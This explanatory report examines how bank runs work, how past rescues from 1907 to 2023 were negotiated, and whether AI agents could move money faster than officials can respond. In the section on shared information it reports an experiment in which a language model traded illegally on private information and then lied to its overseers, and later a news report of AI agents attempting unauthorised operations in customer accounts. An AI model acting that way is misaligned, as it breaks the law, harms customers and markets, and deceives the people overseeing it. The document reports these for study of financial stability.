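# AI speed and human coordination in financial crises

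## Runs, rescues and the AI systems now used in finance

A financial rescue is emergency support for a bank, a fund or a market that can no longer raise the cash it needs. It may be a central bank loan, a government guarantee, a purchase by a stronger competitor or a promise by creditors to wait for repayment. Officials and bankers have usually arranged rescues by telephone and in meetings, over hours or days. AI systems now read financial news, recommend trades and, at a very few firms, act with little human involvement. If such systems come to move deposits and investments on a large scale, a bank could run out of cash before officials and bankers agree on a rescue.

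### How a solvent bank runs out of cash

A bank is solvent when its assets are worth more than its debts. It is liquid when it can pay the debts due today. A bank can be solvent without being liquid, because depositors may ask for their money at any moment while businesses repay their loans over years.

A hypothetical small bank has £100m of assets: £10m in cash, £20m in government bonds and £70m in sound loans to local businesses. It owes depositors £90m, which leaves £10m of equity, the owners' stake. A rumour then leads depositors to withdraw their money. The first £10m of withdrawals uses up the cash. The bank sells its bonds in a hurry for £19m and pays that out as well. It then has to sell its loans, and a buyer with one afternoon to inspect them offers 80p in the pound. For every further £1m it pays out, the bank gives up loans worth £1.25m, and the difference comes out of equity.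 When total withdrawals reach £65m, the equity is gone, and the bank has £25m of loans against £25m of deposits. Those loans would fetch only £20m that day, so if everybody withdraws, the last £5m of deposits goes unpaid. The bank would have repaid every depositor if they had waited.

This is a run, in which many investors or depositors withdraw or sell at once because each fears being last. The fear is reasonable. Staying is safe and earns interest while few others leave, but once withdrawals look likely to pass £65m, leaving early is the only sure way to be repaid in full. Economists call this strategic complementarity, meaning that one party's action makes the same action more attractive to others. It encourages pre-emption, or acting early because those who act first lose least. Because the outcome depends on what other depositors do, even a depositor who knows that the loans are sound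 may leave, and good news about the loans may fail to stop a run. Deposit insurance removes the motive for the people it covers, but it does little for companies with balances far above the limit. Such depositors led the run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023.

A fire sale is forced selling that pushes prices down and so forces others to sell. Investors are usually forced to sell because they have borrowed money. Suppose a hedge fund buys £100m of bonds with £10m from its investors and £90m in loans, and its lenders let it hold assets worth at most ten times the investors' stake. A 2% fall in bond prices cuts the value of the bonds to £98m and the stake to £8m. The fund may now hold only £80m of bonds, so it must sell £18m, nearly a fifth of its holdings, into a market that is already falling. Its sales lower the price for other funds with the same kind of loan, and for any bank that is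 selling bonds to pay depositors.

Both mechanisms operated outside the banks in 2026. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that hedge funds cutting their borrowing had amplified moves in gilts (UK government bonds) after conflict broke out in the Middle East, although the market absorbed the strain. It also noted heavy repayment requests at several funds open to retail investors, some of which limited withdrawals. In *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System*, Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook (2026) linked a wave of withdrawals from US business development companies, funds that lend to businesses, partly to worries about their loans to software firms that AI might displace.

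### Who can help, and whose consent they need

The classic remedy for the small bank is a lender of last resort, a central bank that lends to firms that cannot borrow elsewhere in a crisis. After its cash and bonds have gone, the bank still owes £61m and has £70m of loans. A central bank that lends 90% of the loans' value provides £63m, enough to repay every remaining depositor. The bank keeps the loans, which avoids a fire sale, and repays the central bank as its borrowers repay. The remedy depends on judging whether the bank is solvent and what the loans are worth as security, both of which are hard to do quickly.

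Other parties hold different powers, and the law often requires one party to wait for another before acting. The table lists the main arrangements, with British and American rules as examples.

| Who | What they can do | Whose agreement they need |
|---|---|---|
| Central bank | Lend against collateral; buy assets in a market that has seized up | Nobody's, for loans to eligible banks on published terms. In the UK, the Treasury's for emergency support outside those terms; in the US, the Treasury Secretary's for emergency lending programmes that reach beyond banks |
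| Supervisor | Demand information, restrict a firm's business, judge that a bank is failing | In the UK, the supervisor must consult the Bank of England as resolution authority before it makes that last judgement |
| Deposit insurer | Repay depositors up to a limit; in the US, also take over and sell the failed bank | Nobody's, within the limit, once a bank has failed. To cover larger deposits at extra cost, the US insurer needs votes of its own board and the Federal Reserve Board, then a decision by the Treasury Secretary after consulting the President |
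| Finance ministry | Commit public money, guarantee debts, take a bank into public ownership | The legislature's, where existing law or budgets do not cover the commitment |
| Private firms | Lend to the troubled firm, buy it, or agree not to withdraw | Their own boards' and sometimes shareholders'; the supervisor's, to buy a bank |

A resolution authority winds up or restructures a failing bank while keeping its essential services running. In Britain this is the Bank of England, and in the United States it is usually the deposit insurer, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. One of its tools is bail-in, which turns some of a bank's debt into equity so that investors bear the losses and the bank can keep operating. In the euro area, national central banks grant emergency loans at their own risk, but the Governing Council of the European Central Bank can object by a two-thirds majority.

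These consents exist because an emergency loan to a bank that turns out to be insolvent puts taxpayers' money at risk, and elected governments want a say before that happens. Officials also can't usually order a healthy bank to lend to a weak one. They have to talk the bank into it through moral suasion, which is informal pressure to act in the common interest. Depositors, by contrast, can withdraw their money without anyone's agreement.

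Many of the people involved already know one another. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, includes the Governor, four deputy governors, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, which regulates financial firms' conduct) and outside experts. A Treasury official attends without a vote. Regular meetings help officials understand each other's positions, but they do not replace the legal consents, and the committee does not arrange rescues itself.

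### From trading rules to AI agents

Automation in finance is much older than the current concern about AI, and "AI" covers systems that would behave very differently in a run. This section follows the same rumour about a bank through four of them.

A fixed-rule trading algorithm follows instructions a programmer wrote in advance, such as "sell if the price falls 3% in five minutes". It cannot read a rumour and responds only when the price moves. Cook described such algorithms as simple and rigid, though they operate at nanosecond frequencies. An AI agent is unlikely to place an order faster.

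A machine-learning model learns its rule from past data. It might estimate the chance that the bank's shares will fall tomorrow, or that a given customer will close an account. It can pick up patterns that no programmer wrote down, but bank runs are rare, so it may have few examples to learn from.

A language model used as an adviser can read a rumour about a bank, compare it with the bank's accounts and recommend that a company treasurer move the firm's cash. The treasurer still makes the transfer, but can decide sooner after the news appears because there is no need to wait a morning for an analyst's assessment.

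An AI agent carries out a chain of actions towards a goal, with little or no human approval of each step. Given the goal of keeping the company's cash safe, it could read the same rumour, choose another bank and send the payment. In her speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that generative systems produced content on request at the start of the decade, that developers trained systems to reason through requests from late 2024, and that agents can now chain actions together (Breeden, 2026).

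The adviser and the agent may run on the same model. They differ in the permissions a firm gives them, such as access to an account, a spending limit, or a list of actions that need a signature. A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve an action before it happens, and a human on the loop if it acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. Moving from the first arrangement to the second may require only a change of settings and a committee's approval, which is one reason adoption figures may quickly go out of date.

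### How far firms have gone

The best available measure for Britain is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, published on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, including banks, insurers and investment firms, but only 105 completed the full version with the detailed questions on agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and a further 14% planned to within a year.

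The 80% is easy to misread, because the survey used "agent" for systems that leave the decision to a person as well as for those that act. The breakdown by level of autonomy is more informative:

| What the firm's agents may do | Share of full respondents |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
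| Start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time | 2% |

The levels overlap, since one firm can run several agents. In a sample of 105, the 2% amounts to about two firms. The most common uses were office productivity and coding. No more than 9% used agents, or expected to in the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. Large trading firms appear similarly cautious. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays the Financial Times.

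The survey has several limits as a guide for crisis planners. Participation was voluntary, according to *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), which the law firm Burges Salmon published when the survey opened, and firms described their own systems. The percentages count firms and don't measure how much money agents control, so the two firms with broad autonomy might be negligible or might matter a great deal. The share of firms using any AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026, but the regulators warned that the respondents and the scope of the survey had changed, which weakens the comparison.

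The survey has a larger gap for anyone worried about runs, because it asked financial firms about their own agents. The money in a bank run belongs to customers, and a company treasurer or a saver may use software that the bank did not supply. Breeden said in June that consumers had so far used agents mainly for recommendations and still carried out the transactions themselves. That is starting to change. Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported that NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were preparing trials with retail customers, and that agents could, for example, move idle cash into better-paying accounts. An agent that can move money to earn an extra half a per cent of interest already has the access it would need to move that money out of a troubled bank. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that some financial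 institutions have restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts.

Outside companies provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier, and the three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. According to 凤凰网's account of the results, only 24% of firms said they understood the third-party systems in depth. A bank without that understanding would struggle to predict how a supplier's system will respond to a new kind of panic, or whether its competitors' systems will respond in the same way.

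In November 2026 the Financial Policy Committee judged that the use of agentic AI in systemically important functions was still limited, Business Quarter reported, and asked for safeguards to develop as firms give these systems more authority. The July *Financial Stability Report* had reached much the same view of trading, where firms were using more autonomous systems mainly for research, coding support and surveillance. But the Bank of England also told Parliament's Treasury Committee, in its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", because firms intend to deploy more advanced AI. Both statements are credible, so a plan for a crisis this winter should assume that people still make most of the large decisions to sell or withdraw, often with advice from an AI system. That assumption would be unwise in a plan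 meant to last five years.

### Response time and time to exhaustion

The committee specifically worried that autonomous systems could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving firms and regulators less time to respond. That time can be measured in hours using a firm's time to exhaustion, which is how long it can pay withdrawals from the cash it can reach, at a given rate of outflow. If the small bank can turn its bonds into cash the same day, it can reach £29m without selling loans. At an outflow of £2m an hour, that lasts fourteen and a half hours.

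Response time is the time authorities need to detect trouble, decide what to do and carry it out. Suppose supervisors take two hours to notice the withdrawals, officials take six to agree on a loan, and the central bank takes three to value the collateral and send the money. Help arrives after eleven hours, three and a half hours before the cash would run out. If customers withdraw four times as fast, the cash lasts a little over three and a half hours and runs out before officials have agreed on the loan. The bank's loans are equally sound in both cases. An authority or a bank that wants to know whether it is prepared therefore needs to measure whether response time is shorter than time to exhaustion before it considers technology.

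## What a negotiated rescue requires and how long it takes

The eleven hours officials needed to save the small bank were an assumption. Past rescues give a better idea of how long people take. A negotiated rescue depends on parties who are free to refuse, such as competing banks, potential buyers and ministers. In the episodes below, the talks lasted between one hour and five days. Participants spent most of that time finding out what the troubled firm owned, persuading others to share the cost and obtaining legal consents.

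*On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) describes how authorities resolve the most severe crises. Officials who normally guard their separate mandates meet the affected firms and political leaders, usually with a minister in charge, and discuss previously confidential information. Danielsson and Uthemann think this process can be highly robust because the participants bring different experience, understand one another's aims and can improvise. One of their examples is Sweden's central bank, which in 1992 devised the now standard method of separating a failing bank's good assets from its bad ones.

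### J. P. Morgan's meetings in 1907

The United States had no central bank in 1907, and the banker J. P. Morgan did much of what a central bank would do now. On Tuesday 22 October depositors rushed to withdraw their money from the Knickerbocker Trust Company, a lightly regulated kind of bank. Morgan had asked Benjamin Strong, a younger banker, to examine its books. Strong could not establish in time whether it was solvent, and Morgan declined to help. The Knickerbocker paid out about $8m in under three hours and closed shortly after noon.

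The run moved to the Trust Company of America. Strong examined that firm too, and on Wednesday afternoon he told Morgan that it was solvent. Morgan and two other bankers lent it about $3m against securities before the business day ended. That night the heads of other trust companies agreed to lend it another $8.25m.

On Thursday, brokers at the stock exchange could no longer borrow. The exchange's president told Morgan at about 1.30pm that the exchange would have to close early. Bank presidents began to arrive at Morgan's office at 2pm, and he asked them for $25m. By 2.16pm they had pledged $23.6m, and the money reached the exchange at 2.30pm. Morgan could move this fast because he was asking for a simple secured loan and each bank president could commit his own bank's cash.

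A harder negotiation followed on the night of Saturday 2 November. Morgan gathered the heads of the trust companies in his library and asked them to raise $25m for the weaker ones. They were reluctant to pay for their competitors' mistakes. Morgan locked the doors, and they signed at about 4.45 on Sunday morning. The wider settlement also required US Steel to buy a company whose shares a fragile broker had pledged as collateral for loans. US Steel feared prosecution under competition law, so two of its leaders travelled overnight to Washington. On Monday, minutes before the exchange opened, President Theodore Roosevelt told them he would not object.

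### Long-Term Capital Management, September 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was an American hedge fund that held more than $100bn of assets on a few billion dollars of investors' money. It lost heavily after Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998. On Friday 18 September, William McDonough, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, called senior Wall Street figures about market conditions, and they brought up LTCM. His colleague Peter Fisher went to the fund's office that Sunday to look at its positions. Most lenders knew only their own trades with LTCM, so they could not tell how many others would sell the same assets if it defaulted.

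Fisher brought the largest lenders together on Tuesday morning and a wider group that evening. The talks paused on Wednesday while the fund considered a rival offer from a group that included the investor Warren Buffett. The offer lapsed at 12.30pm after the fund's head, John Meriwether, said he lacked the authority to accept it. The banks settled on their own plan that evening and completed it the following Monday. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Systemic Risk and the Long-Term Capital Management Rescue* (1999), 13 banks put in $3.6bn and received 90% of the fund. Bear Stearns, which processed LTCM's trades, refused to contribute, and a few others paid less than the standard share.

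The New York Fed supplied a meeting room and an invitation that large banks were reluctant to decline, but it lent no money. Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan told Congress that the New York Fed's efforts aimed solely to make "an orderly private-sector adjustment" more likely (Greenspan (1998), in *Private-sector refinancing of the large hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management*). *Statement by William J. McDonough* (1998) describes the bank's role as limited and explains its judgement that abruptly closing out the fund's positions would have posed unacceptable risks to the American economy.

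Markets stayed open through most of these talks. LTCM lost more than $500m on Monday 21 September, while the banks were still deciding whether to meet. According to CNNfn's *Fed chief defends bailout* (1998), Greenspan argued that a speedy resolution was needed because markets were volatile.

### Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, 2008

Bear Stearns, an American investment bank, relied on short-term loans that its lenders could decline to renew each day. Its reserve of cash and easily sold securities fell from about $18bn on Monday 10 March 2008 to about $2bn by Thursday evening. Its chief executive, Alan Schwartz, called Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, to ask for help. Bear told regulators that without help it would file for bankruptcy in the morning.

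Staff from JPMorgan and the New York Fed went through Bear's books overnight. In a conference call at about 5am on Friday, the leaders of the Federal Reserve, the New York Fed and the Treasury agreed to lend Bear $12.9bn through JPMorgan. The law normally required five Federal Reserve governors to vote for such a loan. Only four were available, so the Fed used an emergency exception.

The loan gave Bear one more trading day, in which its shares fell by almost half. That evening Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and Timothy Geithner, president of the New York Fed, told Schwartz to find a buyer before Asian markets opened on Monday. JPMorgan examined Bear's assets over the weekend and drew back on Sunday morning because it was unsure what the mortgages were worth. The Fed revived the deal by agreeing to finance $30bn of the assets. JPMorgan announced that evening that it would pay $2 a share.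 A week later it raised the price to $10 to win over Bear's shareholders.

Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank, reached the same point in September. "No one was going to trade with us," one person recalled in the World Economic Forum's *Lessons from dealing with the collapse of Lehman Brothers* (2019). At 6pm on Friday 12 September, Paulson and Geithner met the heads of Wall Street's largest firms at the New York Fed. Paulson told them not to expect public money and asked them to finance the assets that a buyer of Lehman would not take. Teams from rival banks spent Saturday trying to value Lehman's property holdings. Bank of America, a potential buyer, turned to Merrill Lynch instead. By Sunday morning the firms had a provisional plan to finance the unwanted assets, and Barclays was willing to buy the rest of Lehman.

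The plan then failed because it needed a consent that none of the negotiators could give. The New York Fed wanted Barclays to guarantee Lehman's trades until the sale closed, but British rules required Barclays' shareholders to vote on the guarantee first. The Financial Services Authority, then the British regulator, would not waive the vote, and the British government did not overrule it. Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday.

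### Credit Suisse, March 2023

Customers withdrew large sums from Credit Suisse in autumn 2022. On Wednesday 15 March 2023 the chair of the Swiss bank's largest shareholder ruled out investing more, and the bank's shares fell by as much as 30%. That evening the central bank and the supervisor, FINMA, announced that the central bank would lend to Credit Suisse if necessary. A few hours later Credit Suisse said it would borrow up to 50bn Swiss francs, but customers kept withdrawing money.

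The Swiss authorities wanted UBS, the country's largest bank, to buy its rival Credit Suisse before markets opened on Monday. UBS had only days to examine a bank with assets of about 500bn francs, and it asked for protection against losses it could not measure in that time. The government agreed to cover up to 9bn francs of losses on certain assets after UBS had borne the first 5bn. Shareholders of both banks would normally have voted on the merger, but the government removed that requirement by emergency decree. Officials announced the 3bn-franc sale on Sunday evening. Danielsson and Uthemann cite Credit Suisse as a case in which existing law obstructed the rescue, and argue that only political leaders have the legitimacy to change or bypass the law in such a crisis.

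### How much time closed markets provided

Stock market hours give a rough measure of how much of each negotiation took place while investors could react to it.

| Talks | Approximate length | Hours the main stock market was open | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to New York brokers, 24 October 1907 | 1 hour | 1 | Agreed |
| Support for trust companies, 2–3 November 1907 | One night | 0 | Agreed |
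| LTCM, 18–23 September 1998 | 5 days | 20 or more | Agreed |
| Bear Stearns, first loan, 13–14 March 2008 | 13 hours | 0 | Agreed |
| Bear Stearns, sale, 14–16 March 2008 | 2½ days | 6½ | Agreed |
| Lehman Brothers, 12–14 September 2008 | Under 2 days | 0 | Failed |
| Credit Suisse, 15–19 March 2023 | 4 days | 17 | Agreed |

Lending was much faster than selling or recapitalising a whole firm, because a lender needs to know that its collateral covers the loan, while a buyer takes on the whole firm, including losses that nobody has found yet. An authority that plans to rely on an emergency sale should therefore assume that it will take days, and should work out how the firm will be funded until then. Bear Stearns and Credit Suisse both needed central bank money to keep operating until the weekend.

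In *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of teaching slides for his textbook, Danielsson (2026) says that AI agents react within seconds, firms withdraw liquidity over minutes to hours, and the policy response takes days to weeks. Judging by the figures above, days to weeks is about right for a sale but too long for a first emergency loan, which officials have produced overnight and Morgan's bankers produced within an hour.

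### Weekends and closed rooms

A weekend helps because most customers cannot move large sums and the main markets are closed. Part of that protection has already gone, for reasons unrelated to AI. Since October 2025, euro-area banks have had to let customers send instant payments at any hour. Cryptocurrency markets never close. In March 2023, USDC, a digital token meant to be worth one dollar, fell below 90 cents on a Saturday after its issuer disclosed that it had $3.3bn at the failed Silicon Valley Bank. US officials did not announce until the next day that they would protect the bank's depositors.

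Automated systems could make greater use of those hours because an AI agent can act at 3am on Sunday, when a company treasurer may be asleep. Experts cited in a report on round-the-clock finance by the Thai news outlet bangkokbiznews (2026) warned that banks' AI systems might all hoard cash or sell at once, faster than people could prepare, though this is still a forecast. A planner can already list which payment systems and markets stay open from Friday evening to Monday morning, and what limits apply to each.

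Meeting in private lets competitors discuss a firm's weakness without starting the run they hope to prevent, and it assures each that the others are not selling in the meantime. This assurance can fail even when people make all the decisions. In March 2021 Archegos, an investment firm that had borrowed from several banks to bet on a few shares, could not meet their demands for cash. The banks discussed an orderly sale of the shares but did not agree on one. Danielsson notes that Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold first and lost little, while the slowest to react, Credit Suisse and Nomura, lost $5.5bn and $2.87bn.

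Automation could make this problem worse even if everyone acts in good faith. A bank's chief executive might join the talks at 6pm intending to hold the bank's positions, while an automated system keeps selling because prices have crossed a limit. By midnight the figures used in the talks would be out of date, and the other banks would have reason to suspect that they were being misled.

### Moral suasion, promises and shared information

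Moral suasion works best when a rescue is worth more to the group than it costs but each member would prefer the others to pay. Suppose that ten banks would each lose £400m if a hedge fund failed, and that a rescue costs £3bn, or £300m each, which we assume for simplicity they will not get back. If one bank refuses, the other nine pay £333m each, which is still less than £400m. If two refuse, the other eight pay £375m each. If three refuse, the other seven would have to pay £429m each, which is more than they would lose if the fund failed. An official who has all ten in one room can point out how close they are to that limit, and each bank can see who is refusing.

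Now suppose three of the banks have automated systems that reduce their risk during the talks, so that each would lose only £250m if the fund failed. Paying £300m no longer makes sense for them, so they drop out and the rescue collapses, even though the officials are as persuasive as before. The banks' selling has probably also pushed down the value of the fund's assets and raised the cost of saving it.

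Danielsson argues more broadly, in *How authorities should tackle AI challenges*, that once firms delegate key decisions to autonomous systems, supervisors' "traditional levers of incentives, penalties and reputational pressure lose traction". Fines and lost bonuses, he argues, mean nothing to an algorithm. This is the closest that he or Uthemann comes to saying that moral suasion will stop working. It is only partly convincing, because penalties still matter to the executives who choose a system's goals and permissions. The difficulty is timing, since even if an official can change an executive's mind in an hour, the bank won't behave differently until somebody changes the system's instructions.

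That delay also affects promises to lend. When a chief executive promises on Saturday night to keep lending to a weak competitor, the promise is credible only if the bank knows which of its systems could act against it. Three separate systems may control the competitor's credit limit, the bank's demands for collateral and its cash management. Supervisors could ask each large firm who can suspend all three at the weekend, and then time how long it takes.

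A firm may also be unable to predict what its own system will do. The European Central Bank's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment by the bank's researchers in which language models acting as investors were less prone to runs than a simpler kind of learning algorithm but behaved in varied and unpredictable ways. Danielsson suggests in World Commerce Review's *AI and stability* that firms probably do not know how they themselves will react to extreme stress either. But a colleague or an official can telephone a person who hesitates and argue with them.

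Private disclosure of positions carries a further risk because a troubled firm has to show its books to potential rescuers, who are often its competitors and could profit by trading against it. Danielsson and Uthemann give LTCM as an example of market participants creating or amplifying stress for profit. Banks try to prevent such trading by separating the people who see confidential information from those who trade. They would also have to keep that information from their AI systems. *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers told a language model to comply with securities laws and maximise profits. Given private information, the model traded on it illegally and then lied to its overseers.

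Trust between particular people is harder to test. Schwartz could ring Dimon directly, and Morgan relied on Strong's judgement of a balance sheet. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, warned that automation could erode junior jobs in risk and operations and so weaken oversight over time. During rescue talks, a chief executive calls the people in these jobs to ask what the bank owns. The most experienced of them also tend to become the next generation of negotiators.

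### What has happened so far

No rescue is known to have failed because an AI system kept selling, so the argument that AI will leave too little time to negotiate rests on economic reasoning and on episodes in which people or simple algorithms moved too fast. Danielsson and Uthemann have made this argument most fully. Their many papers repeat the same reasoning and should count as one line of argument. Their central claim is that crises that once took days or weeks will take minutes or hours, because every AI system that decides to run will try to be first. Writing for the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics (2025), they concluded that most current forms of official support are likely to be too slow because they depend on human decisions "and even committee meetings".

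Danielsson and Uthemann also argue that slow rescues could cause runs, because a private AI system will consider the expected official response when deciding whether to run, and may run early if it expects help to come late. The same is true of a human treasurer who remembers Lehman. AI may make the effect stronger if many systems reach the same judgement together, but nobody has yet measured this in a real crisis.

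Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned in November 2026 that AI agents could compress bank runs into minutes by moving customers' deposits automatically, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026). The same report said that large banks had already found AI agents attempting unauthorised operations in retail accounts. Those attempts do not show that agents would move money together in a panic.

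Others expect slower change. Crosman (2026) reported in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make agents unlikely to sweep consumers' money out of banks soon. Danielsson's own 2025 slides describe finance as largely keeping a human in the loop but moving towards having people on the loop. He also calls promises to always keep a person involved "usually not credible" so long as AI brings significant savings. British firms still use agents mostly to support people's decisions, which leaves time to settle who can override an automated system before a crisis begins.

 

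### Weaknesses of informal rescues and what AI could improve

Informal rescues often came late or treated people unfairly. The Knickerbocker closed before Strong could finish his examination, and Lehman failed after a full weekend of talks. In 1907 Morgan, who had helped to create US Steel, arranged for it to buy a competitor cheaply. The Congressional Research Service noted that many people criticised the Fed's part in the LTCM rescue even though it used no government money. In Switzerland, FINMA wiped out about 16bn francs of Credit Suisse's bonds while shareholders, who normally lose their money first, received 3bn. A Swiss court ruled in October 2025 that FINMA had lacked a legal basis for wiping out the bonds, and FINMA appealed.

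Executives can also still override their systems, and automation might make their promises easier to keep. A chief executive who promised in 1998 to hold the bank's positions had to rely on many traders to comply. A single instruction could now change the limits on every automated desk. Danielsson objects that firms cannot simply turn off AI systems they depend on, but this applies more to a full shutdown than to an order to stop selling one firm's assets.

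Officials can still gather the right people. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell and the heads of major American banks met behind closed doors in April 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026). But they met to discuss the cyber risks of an AI model called Mythos, and nobody had to commit money before a market opened.

AI could help most with the work that delayed Strong in 1907 and JPMorgan in 2008, which was finding out what a firm owned and what it was worth. Language models can read thousands of loan contracts overnight and flag the unusual ones. In *How the Financial Authorities Can Respond to AI Threats to Financial Stability*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) propose that an authority's AI system could also simulate responses during a crisis, such as emergency lending or a bailout, so that officials can compare them.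 They warn in their 2025 paper that AI is least reliable in unprecedented situations, because it has little relevant data to learn from. A quick valuation of ordinary business loans therefore deserves more trust than a forecast of how markets will react to a bailout.

Faster analysis might have saved the Knickerbocker, if it was solvent, but it would not have saved Lehman, because the final obstacle was a shareholder vote. If AI cut the time needed to value the small bank's collateral and send the money from three hours to half an hour, help would still take eight and a half hours, because officials would spend six of them reaching agreement. At the faster rate of withdrawal, the bank's cash would last little more than three and a half hours.

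## Measuring how fast money can leave

Comparing response time with time to exhaustion requires only a few figures, and a bank's treasury staff can supply most of them in an afternoon. The rate of outflow is the hardest to estimate because past runs differ so widely.

### Working out time to exhaustion

Suppose a large bank has $100bn of deposits and $15bn of reachable cash. Reachable cash is money the bank can pay out the same day, including anything it can borrow at once against assets a lender has already valued. It excludes bonds that already back another loan and bonds the bank can't sell before the payment system closes. As with the small bank, the authorities need eleven hours: two to detect the withdrawals, six to decide and three to act.

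Time to exhaustion = reachable cash ÷ outflow per hour

At $1bn an hour, the cash lasts 15 hours, and help arrives four hours before it runs out. At $10bn an hour, it lasts an hour and a half, and the bank stops paying while supervisors are still working out what is happening. The fastest outflow the authorities can cope with is the cash divided by the eleven-hour response time, or about $1.4bn an hour. To last eleven hours at $10bn an hour, the bank would need $110bn in cash, more than all its deposits. Holding more cash is unrealistic at that speed, so the authorities have to respond faster or customers have to withdraw more slowly.

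Runs tend to accelerate, so assuming a constant outflow can overstate how long a bank's cash will last. If customers withdraw $0.5bn in the first hour and the amount doubles every hour, $15bn of cash lasts just under five hours. A supervisor who checked after two hours would see $13.5bn left and $1bn leaving in the latest hour, and might conclude that the bank had until the next morning, when it had less than three hours. Planners should start from how fast the largest depositors could leave if they all decided to, and treat the current rate as a minimum.

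### Bank runs from 1984 to 2023

The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023) compares the most severe American bank runs of the past four decades. The last column below shows the average outflow per business day for each run.

| Bank and start of run | Share of deposits insured | Outflow | Business days | Average per business day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
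| Continental Illinois, May 1984 | 15% | 30% | 7 | 4.3% |
| Washington Mutual, September 2008 | 74% | 10.1% | 12 | 0.8% |
| Wachovia, September 2008 | 61% | 4.4% | 15 | 0.3% |
| Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023 | 6% | 25% | 1 | 25% |
| Signature Bank, March 2023 | 10% | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| First Republic, March 2023 | 32% | 57% | 5–10 | 6–11% |

Averages hide the worst days. First Republic lost about 14% of its deposits on the first day and 23% on the next business day.

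Supervisors made a similar calculation for Citibank in 2008. They feared that it would lose 2% of its deposits a day and noted that losing 7.2% would use up its available cash, so the cash would last about three and a half days. If Citibank's customers had withdrawn money as fast as Silicon Valley Bank's did, the cash would have run out in under three hours of an ordinary working day.

The St. Louis Fed thinks smartphones account for only part of the difference. Large companies could already withdraw money electronically by the late 1970s. At Continental Illinois, the lobby stayed calm while staff in the wire room, some of them crying, watched the withdrawal orders arrive. Even in the Great Depression, most of the money left banks by wire. Newer technology probably saved smaller depositors anywhere from several hours to a day or two, and there is little evidence that slow technology delayed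 anyone in 1984 or 2008 by more than that.

The St. Louis Fed puts more weight on who the depositors were. Continental's corporate customers came from many industries. Silicon Valley Bank's customers shared investors and talked to one another, and many of Signature's were cryptocurrency firms that used the bank to pay each other instantly. The 2023 runs were faster than the 1984 run mostly because depositors took less time to hear the news and decide what to do.

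### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and the venture capital firms that invest in them. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Scott and Kortje (2025) calculate in *Lender of Last Resort* that by the end of 2022, the bonds SVB planned to hold until they matured were worth $15.1bn less than their value in its accounts. The bank's equity was about $16bn. Its ten largest depositors had an average of $1.3bn each.

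On Wednesday 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold $21bn of bonds at a loss of $1.8bn and would try to raise $2.25bn from investors. Customers withdrew $42bn the next day. According to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, SVB told supervisors between Thursday evening and Friday morning that it expected customers to withdraw more than $100bn on Friday. California's regulator closed the bank that morning.

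Spread over a ten-hour day, Thursday's withdrawals came to about $4.2bn an hour, and Friday's would have come to $10bn an hour. The hypothetical bank's $15bn would have lasted about three and a half hours at Thursday's rate and an hour and a half at Friday's. SVB's parent company had reported $13.8bn in cash at the end of 2022, slightly less than the hypothetical bank's.

SVB tried to borrow from two lenders on Thursday but was too late in the day for both. It first asked the Federal Home Loan Bank of San Francisco, one of eleven cooperatives that lend to their member banks against collateral such as mortgages. These cooperatives raise the money by issuing debt, so they can generally lend only while markets are open. SVB made its unusually large request at midday in California, which was too late to process that day, according to Fox Business' *How the last-ditch effort to save Silicon Valley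 Bank failed*. SVB turned down a smaller loan and asked the cooperative to transfer $20bn of collateral to the Federal Reserve, so that it could borrow there. The transfer needed several procedural steps. SVB missed the 4pm California time cut-off for the Fed's systems, according to the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, quoted by Future of Capitalism (2023).

A cooperative with a claim on a bank's collateral has to give up its priority before the Fed will lend against the same assets. *FHFA Could Enhance Its Supervision of the Federal Home Loan Banks* (2024), a report by the inspector general of the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which supervises the cooperatives, found that the agency had never issued written guidance on how to handle this handover.

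Accounts differ on whether faster borrowing would have saved SVB. Scott and Kortje argue that the bank was solvent and had substantial collateral, but that operational limits and regulators' decisions kept it from getting a large enough loan. The Federal Reserve concluded that SVB lacked the cash and collateral to meet such large withdrawals. Levine thought it had enough to meet Thursday's withdrawals but might not have survived the weekend.

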